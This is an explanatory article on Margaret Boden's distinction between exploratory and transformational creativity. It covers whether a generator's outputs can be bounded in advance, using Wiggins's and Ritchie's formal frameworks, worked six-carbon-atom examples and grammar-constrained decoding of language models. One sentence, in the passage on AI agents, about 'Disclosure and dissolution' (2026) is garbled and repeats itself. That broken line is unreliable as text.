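# Exploratory and transformational creativity, and whether a generator's outputs can be bounded in advance

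## Searching a space of ideas versus changing it

Exploratory and transformational creativity are two of the three kinds of creativity that Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, distinguished in her book *The Creative Mind* (1990). Exploratory creativity finds something new within the existing rules of a style of thinking, as when a poet writes a new sonnet. Transformational creativity changes the rules, making possible things that the style used to exclude. Boden wanted to explain how people come to have original ideas, but her distinction also bears on how much anyone can say in advance about what a generator can and cannot produce. A generator here is any process, human or machine, that produces artefacts such as texts, images, moves, proofs or programs. Its outputs seem easier to bound if its rules are fixed than if it can change them.

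Boden's third kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. It works by association, which she distinguished from the grammar-like rules that define a style.

### Conceptual spaces

Boden's name for a rule-governed style is a conceptual space. In her *Précis of The creative mind* (1994), a summary of the book for fellow researchers, she explained it as a generative system, that is, a set of rules that fixes a range of possible structures. English grammar fixes the set of English sentences, and the rules of chess fix the legal games. Tonal harmony, the system of keys behind Western music from the Renaissance to the end of the nineteenth century, does the same for tonal pieces. A conceptual space, then, is the set of artefacts that the accepted rules of a domain allow. Membership does not depend on anyone's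 having produced the artefact. Boden asks, as an example of a question about such a set, whether 3,591,471 is a prime number, and the answer was there before she asked. (It is not prime: its digits add up to 30, so 3 divides it.)

These sets differ enormously in size. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, which allows 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 patterns, and real games reach only some of them. Boden remarks in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to the 2004 edition of her book, that players have long since made every possible move. Other sets are definite but too large for anyone to list. Chess is finite but astronomically large, and Boden thinks nobody will ever exhaust the sonnets.

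The rules of chess are written down, but those of a style of painting or building are mostly habits and are hard to write down. Boden (1994), in a lecture called *Creativity*, describes an expert on Frank Lloyd Wright who called the balance of his Prairie Houses "occult". Koning and Eizenberg then wrote a grammar of box shapes that generates Wright's houses, along with new ones that trained viewers accept as the same style. Hersey and Freedman wrote a program that does something similar for Palladio's villas, though its early versions drew plans that were plainly not Palladian. So a written set of rules always defines some set of artefacts, but people who know the style have to judge whether it is the set they intended. Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, doubted that the notion of a space defined by rules fits sculpture or drawing at all, since a sculptor carving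 a block of marble is not combining elements by rule.

### The test for radical novelty

Some ideas seem new in a deeper way than others, and Boden used conceptual spaces to define the difference precisely. An idea is merely new if the rules that generate the familiar ideas could also have generated it, and radically new if they could not have generated it before.

Boden's example of mere newness is a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had thought of it before, but any competent speaker could have, using the grammar they already had. It doesn't change the space of possible English sentences, so it is exploration at most.

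Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring changed the space of ideas. Chemists before him assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and no search under that rule could find a ring. But a string did not fit the valencies of benzene's atoms (the number of bonds each can form). By his own account, Kekulé was dozing in front of the fire when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Boden interprets the episode as the negation of a constraint, in which "open curve" became "closed curve". Chemists could then explore the field of aromatic compounds, and did so for many years.

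Music changed more slowly. A tonal piece starts in a home key and must finish in it. At first composers allowed themselves perhaps one excursion into a related key, then more and bolder ones, until in the late nineteenth century a single bar might contain several and a listener could identify the home key only from the beginning and the end. On Boden's account, composers up to that point were exploring possibilities that tonality had contained from the start. Then Schoenberg dropped the home key altogether. He also proposed new constraints, such as using every note of the chromatic scale, so atonal music is a conceptual space in its own right, though nobody in 1850 could have derived it from the rules of tonal harmony.

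"New" here means new to whoever has the idea, which Boden called P-creativity (for "psychological"). She reserved H-creativity for ideas that are new in all of history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve is P-creative, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. P-creativity is the relevant sense when asking what a generator can produce. If a program built to draw only string molecules draws benzene, it has done something its rules excluded, even though chemists already knew about benzene.

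Boden also separated the test from the question of how an idea came about. Gelernter's geometry program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and its written proof matches one by Pappus, a fourth-century mathematician. Pappus imagined lifting the triangle and putting it back turned over, which takes a third dimension that plane geometry lacks. The program had no representation of a third dimension. It handled triangles as lists of three letters and found the proof by brute search. Both reached the same proof, but only Pappus stepped outside the rules to do it. An observer who sees only the outputs may therefore be unable to tell exploration from transformation.

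Whether an idea "could" have arisen depends on what it is judged against. In her lecture, Boden granted that the ring was impossible relative to the chemistry but not relative to everything in Kekulé's mind, because his mind included ways of transforming spaces. This concession leaves room for others' doubts about how sharp the distinction is between exploring a space and transforming it.

### Tweaks and transformations

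Boden compares a small rule change, a "tweak", to opening the door of an unvisited room in an existing house, and a transformation to the sudden appearance of a new house of a different kind. The more that depends on a rule, the larger the change. In the Prairie House grammar, choices about balconies come late and affect little, whereas the fireplace comes early and most of the plan follows from it. Palladio built virtually no curves, so a neo-Palladian villa with semicircular window bays departs from his practice, but it is still recognisably his kind of house, and Boden calls the change a tweak.

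Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, admitted that any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, but concluded that it was probably best to count tweaks as exploration. That is sensible for a historian of style but awkward for a client who has specified "no curved walls", because a villa with curved bays breaks the specification whether or not a critic would call it transformed. For questions about what a generator can produce, exploration has to mean that every rule stays the same.

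### Programs that can only explore

In the abstract of her *Précis of The creative mind* (1994), Boden wrote that most AI models of creativity could explore a space of ideas but not change it, because "they have no self-reflexive maps enabling them to change their own rules". She added that a few did have such maps.

One of her examples shows what such a map would be. A version of AARON, the drawing program of the painter Harold Cohen, drew acrobats in fairly realistic poses but could not draw one with a single arm. Two arms were built into the drawing procedure, and the program had no separate entry such as "number of arms: 2" that another rule could have changed to 1. This is a defect in a model of imagination, but it also lets anyone say in advance that the program will never draw a one-armed acrobat. A picture may still show only one of an acrobat's arms if another figure hides the second.

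Two image programs from the early 1990s illustrate the contrast. Both mutate the code that draws an image, and a person picks the most attractive results to breed from. The sculptor William Latham used a program that mutates only superficial parts of the code, such as numbers. A whirly shape can become very whirly, but its code can never turn into code for rectangles. Boden says the program may push towards the boundaries of its style but never pass them. In Karl Sims's program, mutation can join two pieces of drawing code or nest one inside another. The offspring may look nothing like the parents, and even Sims, with a print-out of the altered code, could not say exactly how an image had come from the previous generation.

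Boden agreed with the common objection that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, but answered that the program may contain rules for changing itself.

Her 1994 verdict has a close descendant in Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, who discuss agents that run a large language model in a loop and let its output control software tools. They hold that such agents show combinational and exploratory creativity but not the transformational kind. An agent chooses each action by predicting a likely continuation of text, they argue, and when it writes itself a new tool the same model does the writing, so the tool fills a gap in the space and leaves the space as it was. This is an inference from how the models work. The two authors concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open problem and perhaps an unsolvable one, which leaves their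 negative answer without a test behind it. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) treats *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026)

 counts Boden's three kinds among the frameworks that current AI has outgrown.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) builds her terms into a reasoning method for language models. Its exploratory mode adds candidate solutions while the rules of the problem stay fixed. Its transformational mode alters the rules and assumptions that the method treats as changeable. Both modes keep the task's requirements fixed.

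### Bounds and forecasts

A bound on a generator is a set, described before the generator runs, that is certain to contain every output. It may be far larger than the set of actual outputs. The 19,683 patterns are a bound on noughts and crosses, although many of them never occur. A bound is informative if it excludes something one wants excluded. "Every image will be a grid of coloured dots" is true of Sims's program, but it doesn't rule out any image that a gallery owner might worry about. AARON's drawing procedure does provide an informative bound for a toy-maker whose acrobats must all have two arms. Boden makes value part of the definition of creativity, but value plays no role here, since a bound must contain every output, including worthless ones.

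An output can be bounded without being forecast. Before a coin toss, we know that the result will be heads or tails (unless the coin lands on its edge), but not which. Boden compares the surprise that some evolved images cause to that of a coin which, after many tosses, suddenly shows a wholly unexpected design. Such a design would fall outside the bound, whereas getting tails after calling heads would only make the forecast wrong.

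Boden's remarks on predictability concern forecasts. She wrote that a scientific understanding of creativity does not "make creative ideas predictable". A style leaves many choices open (many words rhyme with "moon"), and something outside the style, such as an accident or a memory, often settles them. People's histories vary too much for anyone to foresee the result in detail. Outputs that can't be forecast can still be bounded. A reader who cannot guess the next line of a limerick can be sure that it will not be an iambic pentameter if the poet keeps to the rules. Forecasts can also succeed without a known bound. A parent who leaves the right gadget on the kitchen table may predict quite well which principle of physics a daughter will work out from it, without knowing the limits of what she might think of.

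A simple reading of Boden's distinction suggests that only exploratory generators can be bounded in advance, because the rules of their space already describe a set that contains whatever they will produce. If a generator can change its rules, it may later produce something outside the set they describe now.

Whether a generator's outputs can be bounded in advance matters a great deal to people who build systems meant to keep innovating without a fixed target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether anyone can constrain such systems so that their products are safe. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints that once suited a system may stop working as the system and its environment change.

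Latham's program is an awkward case for the second half of the thesis. It alters its own code, yet its images stay within a style because it can change only numbers. Defenders of the thesis can answer that changing a number is not changing a rule, but they then have to explain what counts as a rule. The first half looks safer, but it assumes that a generator's search never leads outside the space its rules define. Formal versions of Boden's account separate the rules for searching from the rules for belonging to the space, so that assumption need not hold.

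## Why a search can leave its own space

In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Geraint Wiggins (2006) distinguished the rules that define a conceptual space from the rules for moving around in it. He thought Boden had blurred the two. If the same rules both define and produce sonnets, anything they produce is a sonnet by definition. But if the rules are separate, a poet's working method can nearly always produce a sonnet and occasionally produce a fifteen-line poem, which is outside the space.

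### Wiggins's framework and Ritchie's repair

Wiggins begins with a universe, U, which contains every possible concept. A concept may be a finished artefact, a half-finished one or an abstract idea, and there is also an empty concept, like a blank canvas. He needs U as the source of the artefacts that the old rules excluded and transformation lets in. If a conceptual space filled the whole of U, transformation would have nothing to add to it.

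The acceptability rules, R, give each concept a score between 0 and 1, and the concepts that score 0.5 or more form the conceptual space, C. The value rules, E, score how good a concept is. The search rules, T, take a list of concepts and return a list of concepts to consider next. Wiggins uses lists so that a search can compare or combine several concepts, as a composer might splice two tunes. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) describes R and E as deciding, because they classify the artefacts they receive, and T as enumerating, because it produces artefacts in order.

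A community shares R, while T is the technique of one creator. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale melody in the style of Bach at first sight, with a beginner who struggles to do it at all. Both work under the same R, but the beginner's T may not reach some of the chorales that the style permits.

The artefacts that T can arrive at from a given start form the reachable set. Wiggins put only the empty concept on the start list and allowed any number of steps. Six years later Graeme Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, tidied the definition up. He pointed out a small slip in it: applying T repeatedly gives lists of concepts, so one still has to collect the concepts from the lists. He also let the search start from any set of concepts and, since real programs stop, defined what is reachable in m steps. Write B for the start list and F for one application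 of the search rules. Then:

reachable in m steps = everything on the lists B, F(B), F(F(B)), …, F<sup>m</sup>(B)

With no limit on m, this is the full reachable set.

Ritchie's other repair was to give each system its own outer set, P, in place of a single universe for all systems. P might be all grids of coloured pixels, or all finite sequences of words and punctuation. Wiggins's universe, U, also has to contain every theorem and every design for a food mixer, which doesn't help to describe a program that makes pictures. P always bounds the generator, because F only returns members of P, but the bound is usually uninformative, like the grid of coloured dots that bounds Sims's images. On the simple reading of Boden's distinction, the much smaller set C would also be a bound, and a more informative one.

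### The closure condition

C is a bound exactly when two conditions hold:

- **Start condition:** every artefact on the start list lies in C.
- **Step condition:** whenever the search has arrived at a list whose artefacts all lie in C, the artefacts on the next list all lie in C too.

Induction shows that these conditions are enough. The start list lies inside C by the start condition. If the list after n steps lies inside C, then so does the list after n + 1 steps, by the step condition. So every list lies inside C, however long the search runs, and so does the reachable set, which contains only what is on those lists.

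Both conditions are needed to keep the reachable set inside C. An artefact on the start list counts as reachable in zero steps, so if it lies outside C, the reachable set is not contained in C. If the step condition fails, some list holds an artefact outside C, and that artefact is reachable.

In Wiggins's version the start condition holds automatically, because one of his axioms puts the empty concept in every conceptual space. In Ritchie's version it must be required separately. For example, a chess program given a position with nine white pawns will make legal moves from there, but none of the positions it reaches while all nine pawns remain can occur in a legal game.

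The framework does not guarantee the step condition. As Ritchie notes, F can consult R at every step or ignore it. Wiggins designed F to operate on all of U because he wanted to describe creators who are "not completely well-behaved". The first half of the thesis therefore needs amending, because fixed rules make C a bound only if the search rules respect the acceptability rules.

For a generator that makes random choices, the step condition has to hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) distinguishes searches limited by hard constraints from searches limited only by their own biases. A program biased against rings may draw one only once in a million runs, but the set of ringless drawings still does not bound its outputs.

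### Six carbon atoms

A small version of Kekulé's problem shows the condition both holding and failing. It has six carbon atoms, numbered 1 to 6, and ignores valence, so an atom can bond to any number of others. There are 15 pairs of atoms, each bonded or not, which gives 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 possible bond graphs. These graphs are the outer set.

Suppose R requires the atoms to be connected and contain no ring. Such a graph is called a tree, and it may be a plain chain or have branches. By Cayley's formula there are n<sup>n−2</sup> trees on n numbered points, so six atoms give 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 trees, about 4 per cent of the outer set. The search starts from the chain 1–2–3–4–5–6, which is a tree, so the start condition holds.

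Suppose the only step is to move an end atom, meaning an atom with a single bond. The step breaks that bond and attaches the atom somewhere else. The other five atoms still form a tree, because none of them was connected to the others through the end atom. Attaching one atom to a tree by one bond cannot close a ring or leave a loose piece. The step condition therefore holds, and any number of moves will still give a tree.

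From the starting chain, the search can move each of the two end atoms to four new places, so it can reach eight new trees in one move, or nine trees counting the start. With no limit on moves, it can reach all 1,296, because it can turn every tree into the same star, in which one atom, the hub, is bonded to all the others. Any atom can be chosen as the hub. As long as some atom has no bond to the hub, the atom farthest from the hub is an end atom, so the search can move it to the hub. At most four such moves produce the star. Every move can be undone, so the search can get from any tree to the star and from the star to any other tree.

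A more restrictive step leaves most of the space unvisited. If an end atom can move only to the opposite end of the chain, the atoms stay in the same circular order, so the search reaches only six chains. The other 1,290 trees are legal but unreachable, like the chorales the beginner cannot produce. C is still a bound, but the list of six chains is a much tighter one.

If the step is instead "add a bond", a new bond in a tree always closes a ring, because any two atoms in a tree already have a path between them. The chain has ten unbonded pairs, and bonding any one of them gives a ring of three to six atoms. Bonding atom 1 to atom 6 gives the bare skeleton of Kekulé's ring. The search reaches this ring without any change to T or to R, which still rejects it.

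Producing a ring is therefore separate from accepting one. Wiggins counts Kekulé's discovery as a change in R, because chemists came to regard rings as legitimate molecules. But a program's search can lead it to draw a ring without any of the rules changing.

| Step | Graphs reachable from the chain, with no limit on steps | Trees among them |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an end atom to the opposite end | 6 | 6 |
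| Move an end atom anywhere | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Add a bond | 1,024 | 1 |

The last row follows because the search can bond any selection of the ten unbonded pairs, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 graphs. Only one of these, the starting chain, is a tree. The search still has a bound, because every graph it reaches contains the original chain and is therefore connected. The step condition determines only whether C is a bound, so when it fails, another set may still be one.

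### Aberration

Wiggins used the term "aberration" for cases where a search reaches artefacts outside the conceptual space. He chose the negative word to reflect the hostility that often greets changes to an accepted artistic style. He called an aberration perfect if all the artefacts outside the space are valuable according to the value rules (E), productive if only some are, and pointless if none are.

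The six-atom chain can give perfect, productive and pointless aberration. Suppose only the ring of six satisfies the value rules E, because it fits the data on benzene. A search that can only join the two ends of the chain has one stray output, the ring of six, so its aberration is perfect. If the search can add any single bond and then stops, it has ten stray outputs, only one of which satisfies E, so its aberration is productive. If no ring satisfied E, the same search's aberration would be pointless.

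All three kinds of aberration are the same failure for someone who needs a bound, but Wiggins recommends a different response to each. After a perfect aberration, he would widen R to include the new artefacts, which is already a transformation. After a pointless one, he would leave R alone and retrain T, using the stray artefacts as examples of what to avoid. After a productive one, he would widen R and retrain T.

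Retraining T on a finite set of bad examples does not establish the step condition, because the condition covers every step the search could take and the examples cover only some of them. Wiggins warns that retraining may lose artefacts worth having and allow new aberrations. A search that has learnt to avoid the rings it once drew may still draw others.

Wiggins did not want T to fit R too closely, because he worried that a designer who trained T to match R would be coaching the program and restricting its creativity. He also argued that a system without aberrations will eventually stagnate unless its conceptual space is infinite. The tree-moving search, for example, can produce nothing new after 1,296 trees.

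Whether a search can leave its space also depends on how the space is defined. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) translates the framework into the standard mathematics of step-by-step decisions. In a Markov decision process, a system is always in some state, an agent chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and the action leads with certain probabilities to a next state. In one translation, the artefacts are the states and the conceptual space is the set of all states. Aberration is then impossible, because every action leads to a state in that set.

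In two other translations, the artefacts are single transitions or whole sequences of transitions, and the conceptual space contains those whose probability exceeds a threshold. An unlikely transition that occurs is then an aberration. The same run of an agent can therefore stay inside the conceptual space under one translation and leave it under another. Lahikainen and colleagues consider the absence of aberrations a flaw in the first translation. For bounding outputs, it is useful because it guarantees that they stay inside the space, but only to the extent that the set of states excludes something. The set of legal chess positions excludes a great deal, but if a text editor's states are all possible texts, the guarantee excludes nothing.

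### Building the condition in

Designers who need a bound can choose search rules that satisfy the step condition, instead of discarding bad outputs afterwards. Most of these methods use a slightly more general form of the proof, because a half-built artefact, such as half a sentence, often breaks the rules for finished ones. The designer picks a set of acceptable working states, shows that the search starts in it and never leaves it, and lets the generator stop only at a finished artefact in C. The induction is the same as before, with the working states in place of C.

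A grammar is the oldest method. One such grammar starts with a single atom and repeatedly adds a new atom, with one bond to an existing atom, until there are six. Each step turns a tree into a larger tree, so every output is a tree. The grammar can also produce all 1,296 trees, because any tree can be reduced to a single atom by removing end atoms one at a time, and reversing those steps builds the tree. Here R and T define the same set, as they do in Boden's picture.

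Ritchie's example is MCGONAGALL, a poem generator he built with Manurung and Thompson. It searches with a genetic algorithm, and every candidate text must be well formed under the program's own grammar. A separate score for rhythm and closeness to an intended meaning serves as E. The grammar requirement guarantees only that texts follow the written rules, so a similar requirement would not have prevented the faults in Hersey and Freedman's early villas.

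Computer game designers can use a constraint solver, a program that looks for an arrangement meeting every condition on a list. Suppose a level is a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell is wall or floor. There are 2<sup>100</sup> such grids, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and in most of them the player may well be stuck. The designer adds the condition that an open path must run from the entrance to the exit. The solver fills in cells and backs up when it meets a contradiction. It may try many unworkable layouts along the way, but it returns a level only when every cell has a value and every condition holds. If no such level exists, a correct solver returns nothing.

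### Masking a language model

A language model has no built-in grammar of this kind. It writes a text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. On its own, it can write malformed text in any notation. Grammar-constrained decoding puts a separate program, the masking engine, between the model and its output. The engine tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a legal text. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model chooses from those that remain. In JSON, a common notation for data records, only a space, a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow an opening brace, so the engine removes every token that begins with anything else.

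Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that this works, using the induction above. The working states are the texts that some continuation would make legal. The empty text is one of them if the grammar allows any text at all. By definition, the mask permits only tokens that lead to another such text. The engine permits the end-of-text token only when the text is already legal, so every text that the model itself ends is legal.

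The mask bounds the outputs exactly, but it changes how often legal texts appear. Alpay and Senturk show this with a toy notation that has two legal texts, "a" and "ba". Their model opens with "a" 60 per cent of the time and with "b" 40 per cent, but after "b" it almost always writes another "b", which no legal text contains. Among the legal texts that the model would write without a mask, "ba" makes up about 6 per cent. With the mask it makes up 40 per cent, because every text that opens with "b" must now continue as "ba".

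Masking used to slow models down, but this is now a weaker objection to it. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report computing masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods on complex programming languages, with overall speed close to that of an unmasked model. Masking also doesn't require a model to write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in blanks in any order, and *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes a check that works for them. For example, if a C program so far reads "for (" followed by two blanks, and the model proposes a closing bracket for the second blank, the check searches for a legal program with any one token before the bracket and anything after it. The bracket stays if such a program exists.

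The proof behind the guarantee covers only texts that the model ends itself. In practice, a length limit may cut a text off first, and the output is then a working state, an unfinished text that could have become legal. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 requests for JSON records, with a limit of 120 tokens. An unmasked Llama-3.1-8B model wrote valid JSON 63.7 per cent of the time, and four masking engines raised that to between 88 and 96 per cent. An unmasked Qwen model wrote valid JSON 93.6 per cent of the time, and two of the same engines lowered that very slightly.

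Opening another nested list is always allowed, so a masked model can keep opening lists without ever closing them. When Collura and colleagues raised the token limit to 4,096, the existing methods showed little or no improvement in how often records had the requested fields.

Under their remedy, a partial text counts as a working state only if it can still become legal within the length limit. Before decoding starts, the program computes an upper bound on the number of tokens each partial text needs to become legal. During decoding, it discards any token that would leave this bound higher than the number of tokens remaining. By induction, decoding then produces a finished text within the limit. In their tests, every output was valid. If the program cannot find a short enough completion at the outset, it reports this and returns no text.

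How much such a bound excludes depends on the grammar. An ordinary grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases, allows any name where a column name belongs. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that all 90 queries generated in one test named a column that did not exist, an error they call a ghost reference. The grammar allowed these queries, but the database could not run them. A rule such as "use only names that exist" depends on context, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that the simple machines behind most masking engines are too weak to enforce such rules. The induction still holds for rules of any complexity, provided some procedure can determine, at each step, which tokens keep the text completable.

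Zhang and colleagues' program bounds the names a model can use. It keeps a list of everything that exists, adds each new item when the model declares it, and lets the model choose only from that list wherever a name belongs. The model therefore cannot refer to something that doesn't exist, but the program slows generation by 10.6 to 17.8 per cent compared with XGrammar, a standard masking engine. The list grows as the model writes, so it may end up including names nobody could have predicted. The bound is still fixed before the run begins, because the rule that every name must come from the list never changes.

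The induction assumed a single set of legal texts throughout, so it does not cover a grammar that changes partway through. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) deals with new grammar rules that arrive after the model has written part of its output under the old ones. If the new rules only add possibilities, whatever the model has written can still be continued into a legal text. If they also remove some, the model may be left with an opening that no continuation can make legal.

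## Transformation as a search among rule sets

If a person supplies a new grammar rule halfway through a text, the generator has not transformed anything by itself. Boden was interested in thinkers who find their own new rules, as Kekulé did. A program might do the same by searching for rules much as it searches for artefacts. Transformation would then be exploration of a space of rule sets, and the methods for bounding a search might work there too.

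### Rules as things to edit

Bundy (1994), in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, a commentary on Boden's summary of her book, suggested that transforming a space ("real creativity") is generating from a space ("mere novelty") one level up. A grammar is both a procedure and a piece of data, so one program can follow its rules to write sentences and another can edit the rules. Bundy called the editing program's own rules a metagrammar. A metagrammar for mathematics might have one rule for deleting an axiom (a statement that a theory takes as given) and another for adding one. Each use of these rules turns one theory into another, so the metagrammar generates theories in the way that a grammar generates sentences.

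Bundy also doubted that transformation is always the greater achievement. Anyone can delete an axiom of group theory, and the result will usually be worthless. By contrast, Larry Wos and his coworkers at Argonne National Laboratory used a theorem prover to settle open conjectures, sometimes by generating millions of intermediate formulae. On Boden's account this is only exploration, although a mathematician who found the same proof would get credit for real creativity. Bundy suggested adding a requirement of complexity, so that a proof from a little-explored part of a large space could count for more than a trivial change of rules.

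His example of the deleted axiom is also relevant to bounding a generator's outputs. If a theorem prover loses an axiom, its outputs stay inside the old set, because anything it can prove from fewer axioms it could already prove from all of them. Adding an axiom can let it prove statements that it could not prove before. In Kekulé's chemistry, however, removing a rule enlarged the set of possible structures, because the rule had excluded rings. Knowing that a generator's rules have changed is therefore not enough to tell whether the set of its possible outputs has grown or shrunk.

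### The meta-level

Wiggins formalized the idea. His framework expresses the acceptability rules (R), the search rules (T) and the value rules (E) in a language L, which consists of all strings over some alphabet. A rule set is therefore a string, and a program can search among strings. He describes an exploring system with seven items, and the meta-level, where a system searches among rule sets, with another seven. Two items in each list are interpreters, which turn written rules into scores and searches, and Wiggins expects the same two to work at both levels. The other five correspond as follows.

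| | Searching for artefacts | Searching for rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| What the search moves through | U, all possible concepts | L, all possible strings of rules |
| Language of the rules | L | LL, a language for describing how to build new strings of L from old ones |
| Acceptability rules | R picks out the concepts that belong to the domain | R<sub>L</sub> picks out the rule sets that an interpreter can read |
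| Search rules | T leads from concepts to further concepts | T<sub>L</sub> leads from rule sets to further rule sets |
| Value rules | E scores concepts | E<sub>L</sub> scores rule sets |

The value rules at the meta-level must define what makes one rule set better than another. Wiggins proposed that a change is valuable if it brings in at least one new concept that scores well under the old E. Kekulé's case fits this. Chemists already judged a structure by whether it explained the data, regardless of its shape, so the ring could succeed by the standard that the chains had failed. Wiggins's formula is looser than his description because it omits the condition that the concept be new. A system that changed nothing would satisfy the formula if it could already reach one valued concept.

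Ritchie pointed out that a string in L expresses one rule set but a generator needs three, and that Wiggins had not explained how a single string could stand for all of them. Wiggins also had not defined what it means for one generator to be a transformation of another. In Ritchie's version, the meta-level searches among triples, each made up of an acceptability mapping, a value mapping and a search mapping. All the triples share one outer set, P. A "revision" of a generator is any different triple that the meta-level search can reach from it. A "transformation" is a revision with a different acceptability mapping.

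Even a small outer set allows an enormous number of triples. The six-atom example has 32,768 bond graphs, and an acceptability rule can accept or reject each one, so there are 2<sup>32,768</sup> possible rules, a number with 9,865 digits. But the search mapping in every triple maps lists of members of P to lists of members of P, so whichever triple the meta-level reaches, the generator will still produce one of the same 32,768 graphs. P therefore bounds the outputs however many times the rules change. Within this formalism, the simple reading of Boden's distinction is wrong about transformational generators, because changing the rules does not remove every bound.

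### The price of the outer set

The proof is short because Wiggins took it as axiomatic that U contains every possible concept and that every conceptual space lies inside U. It follows directly that no transformation leads outside U. This bound is an assumption rather than a finding about transformations, and it excludes no possible concept. Wiggins considered limiting U to the concepts relevant to one domain but decided against it, because a creator may borrow an idea from another domain by analogy. Dartnall makes a related complaint about spaces that are too inclusive. He grants that *Hamlet* belongs to the space of word combinations, but says this explains nothing about the play.

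Someone has to choose Ritchie's P, and that choice can exclude a great deal. The outer set for the six atoms records only whether each pair has a bond, so it cannot represent the double bonds in Kekulé's benzene, and no change to R, T or E will make the program draw them. Including them requires a larger outer set, in which each of the 15 pairs has no bond, a single bond or a double bond. That set has 3<sup>15</sup> = 14,348,907 members. Moving to it is not a transformation in Ritchie's sense, because his meta-level compares only generators that share the same P.

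For many programs, P also reflects how the machine is built. If a program's last step is always to fill a grid of pixels, it will never output a tune, however much its other rules change. Nothing comparable fixes the format of a chemist's next idea, and some theorists doubt that anyone could specify an outer set for an open domain.

### Changing R and changing T

Wiggins distinguishes R-transformation, which changes the acceptability rules, from T-transformation, which changes the search rules. Boden's transformational creativity is R-transformation. Because a community shares R, Wiggins thought that a valued change to it amounts to a paradigm shift, even if a small one. A change to T affects one creator's technique, as when a student of Bach's harmony improves, and may give that creator access to new pieces in the same style.

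T matters more than R for bounding outputs, because T produces the artefacts and R only classifies them. In the six-atom example, the old R accepts only the 1,296 trees. Suppose the new R also accepts connected graphs with exactly one ring. Of these, 2,160 have a ring of three atoms (20 ways to choose the three, times 108 ways to attach the others), 1,080 have a ring of four, 360 have a ring of five and 60 have a ring of six. The conceptual space grows by these 3,660 graphs to 4,956, about 15 per cent of the outer set.

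Whether the generator's outputs grow too depends on its search. The table shows how many graphs each of three searches can reach from the chain, with no limit on steps.

| Search rules | Reachable under the old R | Reachable under the new R |
|---|---|---|
| Move an end atom anywhere | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Move an end atom or add a bond | 26,704 | 26,704 |
| Move an end atom or add a bond, but undo any step that gives a graph R rejects | 1,296 | 4,956 |

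A search that only moves end atoms still draws nothing but trees after the rule change, because it has no step that makes a ring, even though rings are now allowed. A search that also adds bonds and ignores R reaches all 26,704 connected graphs, since every connected graph is a tree with some number of extra bonds. It draws the same graphs before and after the rule change, so the new R only lowers the number of aberrations, the outputs outside the conceptual space, from 25,408 to 21,748.

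Only the search that checks each step against R produces anything new, and it does so without changing T. Ritchie's definitions allow this, because his search mapping can use the acceptability mapping. R bounds such a generator only while R stays fixed, so anyone who can edit R controls what the generator makes.

Moving down a column of the table is a T-transformation. If a program starts adding bonds while R stays the same, its reachable set grows from 1,296 graphs to 26,704. Boden would not call this a transformation of chemistry, but the smaller set no longer bounds the program's outputs.

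Wiggins also describes three kinds of "uninspiration", his term for a system's failure to find anything valuable, and they match the three places where a limit can lie. Suppose only a ring of six atoms has value. Under the old R, no acceptable graph has value. Wiggins calls this conceptual uninspiration, and something other than the search has to change, usually R. Under the new R, the ring is acceptable, but a search that only moves end atoms cannot reach it. This is generative uninspiration, and the usual remedy is a new T. If only double bonds have value, the outer set contains nothing valuable. Wiggins calls this case hopeless and leaves the remedy to the designer, who would have to intervene from outside the system.

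### A change of one item

A transformation can be tiny. Wiggins considers a rule change that adds a single concept, c, to the conceptual space:

new C = old C ∪ {c}

In the six-atom example, R might still reject every ring except the one that joins the ends of the original chain, bringing the total to 1,297. Wiggins compares such a change with finding an extremely elusive concept without breaking any rule. Unless c is very significant in itself, he sees no reason to rate the rule change higher. He adds that an outside observer often cannot tell whether a creator reached an idea by a lucky search, a new R or a new T. He concludes that Boden left the boundary between exploration and transformation ill-defined, and that the real difference is the level at which the search takes place.

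Ritchie's definition also counts a difference of one element as a transformation. He remarks that people who think of transformation as radical might want to add a further condition. That would probably suit historians of ideas, but not someone who needs a bound, because a single ring among the outputs is enough to show that the set of trees doesn't contain them all.

### Smaller bounds for generators that change their rules

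P is not the only bound that can survive a change of rules. The induction used for a fixed search also works for a changing one, with one alteration. Let M be the collection of all the search rules that the meta-level can ever put into force. Choose a set of artefacts, B, that meets two conditions:

- every artefact on the start list lies in B;
- every search rule in M, applied to a list whose artefacts all lie in B, gives another list whose artefacts all lie in B.

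The generator will then never leave B, because each step keeps the list in B whichever rule from M is in force. This holds no matter when, how often, or why the rules change.

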